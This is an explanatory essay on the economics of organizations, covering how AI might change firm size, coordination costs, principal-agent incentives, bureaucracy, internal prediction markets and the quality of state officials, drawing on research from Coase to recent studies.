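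AI strengthens the socialist case for central planning because it can extract information from conversations, images and sensor readings that no statistical office could have used. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work, though he expects even benign centralization to have economic and political drawbacks. Even with more computing power, planners still can't learn what customers haven't yet decided or what managers prefer to hide.

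### When AI lowers both costs

AI agents could reduce both the cost of buying from outside a firm and the cost of organizing work inside it, so they could make firms smaller or larger. Coase saw the same difficulty with the telephone. He first wrote that it would tend to make firms larger by helping managers direct people far away. In a footnote he added that it also makes trading easier, and that firms would shrink if it helped trade more than management.

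Whether AI makes the bicycle maker larger or smaller depends on which of the two costs falls by a greater proportion. At first the firm makes ten parts itself, because dealing with a supplier costs $100 and each additional part costs $10 more to manage than the last. If AI halves both figures, the firm still makes ten. If they fall to $40 and $8, it makes five. If they fall to $80 and $4, it makes twenty. AI makes the firm more efficient in all three cases, so a forecast that AI will reduce transaction costs isn't enough to predict the size of firms.

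Economists have argued that AI could make firms either smaller or larger. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting in markets much cheaper, though they also warn of congestion and of sellers who obscure their prices. Cheaper trade on its own would favor smaller firms. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig emphasize savings within the firm. Headquarters used to have to leave decisions to a branch manager because the manager's experience couldn't be transferred. If AI can record that experience and help headquarters interpret it, headquarters can make the decisions itself.

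Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. But American business had been growing more concentrated for decades before modern AI, so rising concentration is weak evidence for their mechanism.

Experience with the internet points the other way. Using census data on American manufacturing, Chris Forman and Kristina McElheran found that the internet's spread meaningfully reduced the goods that firms' plants supplied to one another. The firms that responded most already both supplied themselves and traded with outsiders, so they could shift work between the two without building a new department or finding their first supplier. AI might have a different effect, since the internet carried information but couldn't do a manager's work. The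 growth in one-person businesses in the United States is not clear evidence either, because it began around 2008 and partly reflects changes in taxes and health insurance.

AI also weakens the link between a firm's boundary and its headcount. Coase measured a firm's size by the activities it organizes. A company that replaces an outside call center with its own AI agents has grown by this measure, even if it hires nobody.

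## The cost of dividing work and sharing information

If everyone in a firm wanted the same thing, many of the problems that Williamson described would disappear, including the quarrels over an acquired division's accounts. But as Garicano and Prat (2011) point out in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, people with a common purpose still have to exchange information, coordinate their actions and make joint decisions. This takes time that they could have spent on the work itself.

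### Late projects and crowded teams

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law.

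Newcomers have to learn about a project before they are useful, and teaching them takes time from the people already working on it. If ten programmers have two months of work left and their manager adds five more, each newcomer might produce nothing for the first month and take up all of one colleague's time. The team would then complete five person-months of work instead of ten, and the remaining fifteen would take fifteen people another month. The project would still take two months, and any extra meetings would delay it. With four months of work left, the same recruits would save about three weeks. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies better to people added late in a project than to large teams in general.

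The cost of communication, however, lasts as long as the team does. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If everyone spends 1% of their time on each colleague, the team's output, measured in full-time workers, is

output = n × [1 − 0.01(n − 1)]

If each member of a team spent 1% of their time talking to each of the others, the team's output would peak at about 50 people, who would get as much done as just over 25 people working alone. A team of 100 would get as much done as one person working alone, because everyone would spend 99% of their time talking.

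Real organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders deal with other teams, there are 450 links within teams and 45 among the leaders. The total, 495, is a tenth of the original number, but information passes from one team to another only through their two leaders.

### Passing hard problems upward

Organizations can also save time by passing on only the problems that need an expert. In Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), ordinary workers learn to solve the most common problems and hand the rest to specialists. This makes sense when it is hard to find the right person for each problem.

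Suppose 1,000 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve 90% of them. If each question takes a tenth of a specialist's day, ten specialists can deal with the 100 problems that come up to them. If the specialists fail on 20, two experts above them can take those. A thousand people then benefit from the knowledge of twelve, and don't have to learn the rare cases themselves. In general,

workers per specialist = 1 / (h × u)

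where h is the share of a day that each question takes and u is the share of problems that workers can't solve. Halving either one doubles the number of people a specialist can support.

Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that working in hierarchies raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. They inferred this by fitting a model to lawyers' earnings and how lawyers organize their work, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

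Referring problems to experts works less well when the answer depends on many facts. To decide how much a factory should produce, for example, someone has to combine the sales reports from all the shops it supplies. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, models managers as information processors with limited capacity and asks how many are needed to reach a decision within a given time. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with ten reports. A manager who needs one period to read and add each report takes ten periods alone. Two managers who read five each and then combine their totals take six. Additional managers help less and less. Even with unlimited managers and instant communication, adding n numbers in pairs takes at least log₂ n periods, or about 10 for a thousand numbers and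 20 for a million.

That is a slow increase, but the facts keep changing while the managers add. In the simplest model that Meagher and colleagues study, managers estimate a quantity that drifts at random, and their expected squared error is

error = noise / n + drift × log₂ n

with the logarithm rounded up. Noise is the variance of a single report, and drift is the variance that each period of delay adds. More reports average out the noise, but combining them takes longer. If noise is 100 and drift is 10, the best number of reports is 8. If drift is only 1, it is 64. The managers in this calculation work for free, so delay alone sets the limit.

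Making managers ten times faster has the same effect as making the world change a tenth as fast, so it also raises the best number of reports from 8 to 64. In this model, faster minds make it worthwhile to combine more information, and so to employ more minds.

*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) explains that a large firm can avoid the delay by letting its parts decide separately, but it then becomes in effect several small firms. If headquarters instead combines the parts' forecasts, it has to act on older information than a small firm would. Even so, returns to scale don't always decrease, because a large firm can also share information between its parts, and independent surprises in its markets partly cancel out. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that delegating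 decisions lets hierarchies grow larger, but the top office eventually contributes less than it costs, even though nobody in the model is selfish.

### Groups in the laboratory

It is hard to tell whether a group does badly because its members coordinate poorly or because they don't try hard enough. In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope, alone and together. Pairs pulled with 93% of the total force their members produced alone, and groups of eight with 49%. Eight people together pulled about as hard as four would separately, which corresponds to a β of about 0.66. Ringelmann attributed most of the loss to poor timing.

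In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues placed blindfolded volunteers at the front of a rope, with assistants behind them who only pretended to pull. Because only the volunteer was pulling, poor coordination could not reduce the force, yet volunteers pulled 10% to 15% less hard when they thought they had help. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins measured the losses from both reduced effort and poor coordination by asking people to shout. In real groups of six, each person contributed 36% of the sound they had made alone. When people wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them, they made 74%. Reduced effort, a form of free-riding, therefore explains 26 points of the 64-point loss, and poor coordination explains the other 38.

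Groups can also fail at tasks that take more thought than shouting, such as combining what their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while candidate B had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In another version, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. Together, the four students still had every fact needed to see that A was better, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose A.

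Simple probability explains part of this result. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. In a group of twelve, the figures are 99% and 30%. Adding members brings in new facts, but it doesn't make any one person's private knowledge more likely to come up.

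Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups whose members each held only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all of them. Researchers design these tasks so that the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer, and ordinary committees probably do better. Still, an organization can fail to benefit from employing someone who knows the answer.

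Some groups seem to be better than others at working together, whatever the task. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including puzzles and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. This "collective intelligence" correlated only weakly (0.15) with members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

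Other researchers dispute this. In three studies, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed earlier data the same year and found little support for a single factor. In 2021, a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found the factor again. The way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. It now seems fairly likely that some common factor exists, but its causes are less certain, and we can learn little from groups of this size about a company of 10,000.

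### Work that does not divide

Even a perfectly coordinated group can't speed up steps that have to follow one another. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and it applies equally to people. If a share p of a job can be split among N workers, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

When 95% of a job can be split among workers and the other 5% must be done serially, 100 workers finish it 16.8 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. The scaling exponent falls from about 0.66 at ten workers to 0.16 at a hundred, so extrapolating from small teams would greatly overestimate the speed of large ones. Doubling every worker's speed, by contrast, always doubles the speed of the whole job.

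Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but large organizations often take on larger jobs. If the divisible part grows a hundredfold and the serial part doesn't grow, 100 workers can do about 95 times as much as one worker in the same time.

The work of designing an airliner divides well. Boeing split the design of its 777 among more than 200 teams. The people who design a door need to know the shape of the fuselage, but not how the engines work. The parts still have to fit together at the end, which can go wrong. Engineers working on the Airbus A380 in Germany and France used different versions of the same design software, and some of the wiring did not fit. The resulting delays cost the company billions of euros.

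A game of chess is much harder to divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Four young experts recommended moves, and anyone could discuss them on a bulletin board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The players could divide some of the analysis by exploring different replies to the same move. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already the American women's champion, collected their ideas in a shared tree of variations, which reduced duplicated work. But the team still had to agree on one move at a time. From the 10th move to the 50th, the voters always chose Krush's recommendation, so far fewer than 50,000 people were deciding what to play. Later computer analysis proved that the position after the 50th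 move was a draw. Four moves later, the team played a losing move that Krush had recommended, although the other three experts had recommended moves that would have held the draw.

In 1996 Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters. In 2025 a crowd with advisers drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in a variant that shuffles the starting position. Better organization probably helped the second crowd. *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025) reports that 143,000 people played, so the draw, though impressive for a crowd, was a very small return on the number of people involved.

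Software development has both kinds of work, and AI has recently made writing code much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Coding activity, measured by how many sets of changes developers saved, rose by as much as 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and finished releases rose by only 30%.

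The headline figures for coding activity and releases cover slightly different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous AI agents, which can't release software directly. When those agents are excluded, the increase in coding activity is 140%, still far more than the increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products.

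They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If the two count equally at some stage of production, this means that

output = [½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of A raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with −1 in place of each −3 and of −1/3, and would allow output to double. The bottleneck in software is tighter than that, perhaps because more code also means more to review.

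The study does not directly measure software quality and leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. It also found that developers published more new apps but that downloads and ratings of new apps did not rise overall, so a shortage of users may be another bottleneck. The 26% ceiling in the example depends on H staying at 1. If AI agents learn not only to write software but also to review and release it, H can grow, which would raise the ceiling.

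## Conflicting interests inside organizations

The managers in Radner's models report what they know as accurately as they can, but real managers may have reasons not to. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters had a huge computer model for planning all its factories and sent him to collect the data. The factories' staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. After some months he advised the company to give up the project, partly because people honestly disagreed about the data and partly because he suspected that it was being gamed.

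Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. The agent usually knows more about the work and may want an easier day, a promotion or a bigger department. The loss from these differing interests is an agency cost.

### Paying for results

An obvious remedy is to pay people for what they produce. In the 1990s the American company Safelite, which replaces car windshields, switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windshield. The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from the same installers doing more work, and much of the rest from the firm attracting more productive ones.

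In most jobs, however, results also depend on luck. A salesperson on commission earns less in a recession however hard they work, and most people want extra pay for taking that risk. In the standard model that Holmström presents, the agent gets a fixed wage plus a share α of what they produce. The best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance that luck adds to the results, and c″ is how fast the burden of each extra unit of effort rises. If effort e costs the agent e²/2, then c″ is 1 and the agent chooses an effort of α. With rσ² also equal to 1, the best share is one half. The agent then makes half the efficient effort, and the two sides together gain half as much as they would if the principal could observe effort directly.

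### Sharing the output of a team

Paying for results is harder still when nobody can tell who produced what. Holmström (1982) analyzed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Economists use "moral hazard" to mean the temptation to make less effort or take less care when other people bear some of the consequences.

Suppose a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, effort e costs each member e²/2, and the N members share the output equally. An extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, but the member who makes it gets only 1/N of that unit. The marginal cost of effort is e, so each member stops at e = 1/N. Total output is N × 1/N = 1, however large the team. If everyone made the efficient effort of 1, output would be N, so free-riding reduces the scaling exponent β from 1 to 0.

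No way of dividing the output gives everyone an incentive to make the efficient effort. Each person's pay would have to rise by a full unit whenever output rose by one unit, but there is only one unit to hand out. The difficulty comes from requiring that pay always add up exactly to output, which Border calls budget balance in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*.

Holmström's solution is to bring in an owner who doesn't do the work. A team of ten could agree to share everything if output reaches 10, and to let the owner keep everything if it falls short. Anyone who slacks then loses their whole share, so each member prefers to make the full effort as long as the others do. Holmström concluded that partly separating owners from workers gives firms an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the members.

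Under such a contract, a little bad luck would cost everyone their pay, and the owner would profit from sabotaging the work. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that such contracts don't generally produce efficient effort when the members dislike risk. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the boss observes only the team's total output. It treats the boss's problem much like a statistical test. If luck independently varies each person's output with a standard deviation of one unit, the total for a team of N people has a standard deviation of √N. Someone who produces nothing instead of one unit lowers the total by half a standard deviation in a team of four, but by only a tenth in a team of 100, where the boss will hardly notice.

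The prediction that effort falls to 1/N greatly underestimates how much real people work. It implies that each member of a team of 32 would do about 3% of the efficient amount of work. In the typhoon-mapping experiment by Mao and colleagues, people in the largest teams worked only about 30% less than people working alone. That experiment didn't test Holmström's model, but the gap is very large. People also work because they enjoy the task or don't want to let colleagues down, and in most firms a manager can see at least some of what each person does.

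### Work that is hard to measure

Many firms pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain that this is because most jobs involve several tasks. A salesperson might both make sales, which the firm can count, and protect the firm's reputation, which it can't. A commission on sales then draws time away from protecting the reputation. If the two tasks compete directly for time and the firm has no measure of reputation at all, the best commission is zero, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without one.

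Strong incentives can also reward cheating. Suppose an agent can raise a performance measure by real work or by manipulation, and effort e on either one costs e²/2. If the principal pays α per unit of measured performance, the agent supplies α of each. A unit of real work is worth 1 and a unit of manipulation is worth nothing, so the total gain is α − α². The best α is one half, which yields a gain of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if cheating were impossible. If α is 1, which would be ideal for an honest agent, the cost of manipulation cancels the whole gain from real work.

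Holmström's main example is the bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily and kept raising their targets. Some managers responded by opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties when the scheme came out and another $3 billion in 2020. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They concluded that 178 teachers and principals had taken part, and 11 educators were later convicted of racketeering.

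Firms can avoid some of these problems by giving easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone on a fixed wage. They can also restrict what employees do. Holmström cites research on the electronics industry, where independent sales representatives worked on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products. Employed salespeople received a fixed wage and could sell only their employer's products. Firms were more likely to use employees where performance was hard to judge or where salespeople needed to help one another.

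The firm may therefore willingly accept the weak incentives of Williamson's salaried division manager so that people will attend to things nobody can measure. As a young man at Ahlstrom, Holmström proposed an internal market in which factories would compete for investment funds, but he now thinks that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided.

### Lobbying the boss

Employees on fixed wages still compete for promotions, budgets and pleasant assignments. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) treats the resulting office politics as a cost of giving anyone the authority to decide. Economists call efforts to sway such decisions influence activities. Some are useful, because people with a stake in a decision often know things the boss needs to know. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, and influencing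 the boss takes time they could have spent on their work.

Employees competing for a prize can waste nearly as much as it is worth. Suppose ten employees each value a corner office at $2,000, and the company doesn't care who gets it. If each person's chance equals their share of the total lobbying, a rule the economist Gordon Tullock made famous, each will spend $180 worth of time lobbying, for a total of $1,800. With two contenders, the total would be $1,000. In general, N contenders use up (N − 1)/N of the prize's value, so the waste grows with the number of people who want the same thing.

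Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that efficient organizations limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter greatly to employees but little to the organization. For example, a company does itself little harm by allocating offices by seniority, but choosing the head of a research laboratory that way may put the wrong person in charge for years.

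As Holmström emphasizes, bureaucratic rules are often a remedy for conflicts of interest, though he accepts that they discourage initiative and innovation. That makes it hard to judge from outside whether a slow, rule-bound organization is badly run. Removing the rules might free employees to do much more useful work, or it might start disputes among them over things like offices.

### Officials and their budgets

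Private firms that keep too many useless rules may eventually lose money, but government bureaus rarely face that risk. Tullock, a former diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that officials win promotion by pleasing their superiors and therefore filter out bad news. This deliberate distortion adds to the innocent misunderstandings in Williamson's model of control loss. Anthony Downs described officials as having more varied motives in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). His "climbers" want power and his "conservers" want security, while others care about a policy, their agency or the public. He still expected leaders to lose control as their organizations grew.

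In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen assumed that the heads of bureaus want the largest possible budget because pay, power and prestige come with it. In his model, the legislature knows how much it values a service but not what the service costs, so the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose that a kilometer of road costs $6 million. The first kilometer is worth $10 million to the legislature, and each further kilometer is worth $0.1 million less than the one before. The best length is about 40 km, where the last kilometer is worth what it costs. The roads are then worth about $80 million more than they cost. A budget-maximizing bureau would offer 80 km for $480 million, the most the legislature would pay for the whole package. The last kilometer would be worth only about $2 million. Bureaus in this model are twice as large as they should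 be, and the service costs as much as it is worth, leaving no net benefit.

The evidence that officials try to maximize their budgets is weak. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of American federal agencies had little effect on their employees' salaries, which removes one of the main motives for seeking a larger budget. Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office than run a large operation. In Britain from the late 1980s, top civil servants helped move much of their departments' routine work into separate agencies, which is hard to explain if they wanted to command as many people as possible. Legislators can also check on agencies by comparing costs elsewhere, holding audits and listening to public complaints.

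By 1991 Niskanen had changed his mind and thought that officials try to maximize the money they can spend as they like, which is the part of the budget left after necessary costs. The bureau in the example would then build the right 40 km of road and charge $80 million too much. This version predicts wasteful bureaus of about the right size, and it is harder to test because outsiders can't easily see the necessary costs.

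### Betting markets inside companies

Tullock's point about filtered news also applies to companies, where researchers have tested internal prediction markets as a remedy. Employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the probability. Anyone who knows bad news can profit by betting on it, without having to tell the boss.

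In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compared forecasts from prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries with those of the companies' own experts. In the journal version (2015), they call Koch, a large producer of fuels, chemicals and other materials, "Firm X".

| Company | Subject of the forecasts | Source of the expert forecast | Reduction in mean squared error |
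|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly car sales | Official forecaster | 26% |
| Google | Demand for products | Ranges set by an expert | 27% |
| Koch | Economic indicators and prices | Ranges set by an expert | 8% |
| Koch | Economic indicators and prices | Single threshold set by an expert | 9% |

Squaring the errors exaggerates the differences. The typical error was about 15% smaller at Google, 14% at Ford and 4% to 5% at Koch. Ford's result could also be due to chance (p = 0.10), since it covers only six models over 13 weeks. At Google and Koch, the experts were choosing the possible answers for a market, and may have tried less hard than a professional forecaster would.

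The prediction markets did well considering how little the companies spent on prizes. Google's prizes came to $10,000 a quarter, and Koch offered only recognition. Even though employees could bet anonymously, outside the usual channels to their bosses, their interests and hopes affected their bets. Google's markets overestimated the chance that projects would finish on time by roughly 24 percentage points. Members of a project and their friends tended to bet on its success, while other experienced employees bet against them and made money. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data.

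The markets sometimes changed decisions. A senior Google executive told a company meeting that traders had correctly predicted the firm would keep failing to hire a head for a new project, and joked that he was outraged by the lack of brown-nosing. Managers rethought what kind of candidate they wanted and filled the post in the next quarter.

But at four other companies, senior managers asked for markets to be closed or restricted after prices pointed to trouble with projects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest several possible reasons. Executives may prefer that nobody can measure a project's prospects before it fails. They may already know about the problem and not want to discourage the staff. A market can also create inside information that restricts employees' trading in the company's shares, and Google avoided market questions about its advertising revenue for this reason. *Prediction Markets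 in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) mentions that Google had started a new market, but such markets are rare. This is some evidence that managers don't always want the information their employees have, though they may also think a modest improvement in forecasts isn't worth the trouble.

### A management experiment in India

Firms can also be inefficient because nobody in them knows a better way to work. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this in large textile firms near Mumbai. Fourteen randomly chosen plants received five months of free consulting. Six control plants received one month, in which the consultants only diagnosed problems. The consultants recommended 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, servicing machines regularly and tracking yarn stocks.

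Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, mainly through better quality, higher efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more plants than the control firms. Bloom and colleagues concluded that firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Owners had not heard of some practices and didn't believe that others would be profitable. Assignment was random, but the sample was small, with only twenty plants.

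Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Managers' departures and directors' lack of time were two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice, so part of what the firms had learned depended on particular people.

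A 2011 policy brief from the International Growth Centre explains why well-run firms often didn't grow and drive the others out of business, even though better management is profitable. Members of the owning family held every senior position in every firm in the study, so the number of adult men in the family limited the firm's growth. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". Owners feared that outside managers would steal from them, and slow courts offered little protection. This conflict of interest kept the better firms small, so plants that were inefficient for lack of knowledge could survive.

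### How much of the loss comes from conflict

Few studies separate conflicts of interest from other causes of inefficiency. In the shouting experiment by Latané and colleagues, reduced effort accounted for about two fifths of the loss. Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti studied the prices that Italian public bodies paid for standard goods such as paper and desks. In 2009 they estimated that 83% of the waste brought the officials responsible no benefit, such as a bribe. But some of those officials may have overpaid because they had little reason to look for a better price, which is also an agency problem, so the 17% that did benefit officials is a minimum for the share due to conflicting interests.

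These results suggest that conflicts of interest cause a substantial part of the inefficiency of large organizations, but probably less than half of the inefficiency that researchers can observe directly. Conflict lowers β, the returns to added minds, only if the loss per person grows with the size of the organization. If everyone works 20% less hard than they could, output per head is lower in organizations of every size and β stays the same. Holmström's team model, the statistical difficulty of detecting who is shirking, and competition for top jobs all give reasons to expect the loss per person to grow with size. The roughly constant returns across firms suggest that supervision, fixed wages and rules prevent most of that growth.

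Measurements of waste mostly leave out the losses those precautions cause. The Indian owner with no sons or brothers hires no managers, so he loses nothing to dishonest ones, but his well-run firm stays small. A group whose members reliably shared one goal, as copies of an AI model might, could expand without the risk of dishonest managers.

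## States and the quality of their officials

Rulers have the same problem as the Indian mill owners who trusted only their relatives. No family is large enough to staff a state, so rulers have to give strangers, often in distant places, power over taxes, courts and police. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to collect taxes, enforce the law and deliver services. It depends partly on the number of its officials, but also on who they are and how they work together.

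Researchers can't observe state capacity directly. They often estimate it from tax revenue as a share of national income, because collecting taxes takes good records, fairly honest collectors and some power over rich people. But a capable state may choose low taxes or live off its oil. Researchers also use ratings, sold to investors by commercial firms, of how corrupt or slow each government is. The raters know which economies are doing well, and may give those governments better marks.

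### Merit recruitment and economic growth

Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tried to avoid this bias by asking experts for facts about each bureaucracy instead of opinions about its quality. They were testing the sociologist Max Weber's claim that capitalism grows faster where the state chooses officials on merit and offers them predictable careers. The 126 experts answered questions about the agencies that shaped economic policy in 35 developing countries. They estimated, for example, how many senior officials had entered by examination, how long officials stayed and how their pay compared with private salaries. Scores on a ten-item scale built from the answers ranged from 1 for Kenya to 13.5 for Singapore.

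Countries with higher scores grew faster between 1970 and 1990, with a correlation of 0.67. Among countries with similar income and schooling in 1965, each additional point was associated with 16 percentage points more growth in income per head over the twenty years. A five-point gap is roughly the difference between no growth and growth of 3% a year. Higher-scoring states also tended to have lower government consumption as a share of the economy, so the successful bureaucracies weren't simply the biggest.

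Much of this result comes from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had both high scores and exceptional growth. When Evans and Rauch controlled for whatever else those four had in common, the estimated effect fell by 60%. Growth may also have improved the bureaucracies, since a booming country can pay its officials well. The scores were almost unrelated to countries' initial incomes, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. But the experts gave their answers between 1993 and 1996, when they already knew which countries had succeeded. Later studies that compare each country with its own past, some using records back to 1789, suggest that comparisons between countries greatly overstated the link.

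### Patronage and examinations

A better test is to follow the same official as circumstances change. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, assembled the records of 456 governors in 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, could appoint whomever he liked. Ministers changed about every three years while governors served fixed six-year terms, so a governor might get a new superior halfway through his term who was a relative or had gone to the same elite school.

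Colonial governors who were connected to the minister received posts that paid about 10% more. In the same colony, a governor raised 4% less revenue a year when he was connected than when he wasn't. He also granted more exemptions from customs duties, mainly to the settler elite, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*. The gaps in pay and revenue disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

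The drop in revenue looks like an agency cost. It can't be due to lower ability, because the same man was doing the same job. Officials in London had to judge a governor largely by his own reports, and their main sanction was dismissal, which a friend of the minister had less reason to fear. The loss was fairly small, however, and revenue measures what officials in London wanted from a colony, which may not be what its inhabitants wanted.

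Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, studied British India to find out whether examinations select abler people. The directors of the East India Company had long given official posts to relatives and friends, until examinations replaced this system in the 1850s. For some years afterwards, officers appointed under both systems ran districts. Robertson compared them between 1846 and 1885, controlling for lasting differences between districts and for changes that affected all districts.

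Officers recruited by examination were about 18 percentage points more likely than patronage appointees to earn a good evaluation, though they collected no more land tax. Nearly all of the advantage came from those with the highest examination scores, under whom famines were about half as frequent as under the appointees. The lowest scorers did no better than the appointees. The superiors who wrote the evaluations may have favoured men with high marks, but that wouldn't explain the difference in famines.

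The examinations probably also missed a lot of talent. The few Indians who passed beat their British colleagues by about 1.5 standard deviations in later tests of law, history and languages. Robertson takes this as evidence that the entrance examination discriminated against Indians, but some of the gap may be because the later tests covered Indian languages.

Better recruits don't always produce better results. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced examinations for some American federal jobs. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) found that the act brought people with better professional backgrounds into the customs service and reduced turnover, but didn't make collecting revenue more cost-effective. Customs offices also hired more people into the jobs that were exempt from examinations.

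Patronage can help when the patron knows the candidates well and wants the best one. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Hans-Joachim Voth and Guo Xu found that British naval officers promoted by admirals with whom they had family ties did better in battle than other promoted officers. Admirals needed to win battles, so they had a strong reason to use what they knew about their relatives. Still, Xu's review of historical and modern reforms, *The Economics of Civil Service Protections* (2026), concludes that shielding officials from political interference generally improves public services.

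### The same task in different offices

Tax inspectors and nurses are hard to compare because their work differs, but nearly every public body buys goods like paper and printer ink. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) used data on 16 million Russian public purchases from 2011 to 2016. They sorted the purchases into narrow categories by analyzing the text of the contracts, then compared prices for nearly identical goods. Purchasing officials often changed employers, so the study could separate the official's contribution from the organization's. If a hospital starts paying less when an official arrives, and her old employer starts paying more, she probably caused both changes.

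Officials and their organizations together accounted for 39% of the variance in prices, about half each. If every buyer were equally good, the standard deviation of prices would fall by only about 22%, since √0.61 is 0.78 (assuming that buyers' skill is unrelated to the other causes of high prices). Even so, Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of buyers to the level of the 75th percentile would save about 12% of spending, or $10 billion a year.

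The state could save this money without hiring anyone. Better purchasing raises what each official achieves but need not change β, and the improvement would not show up in a count of staff.

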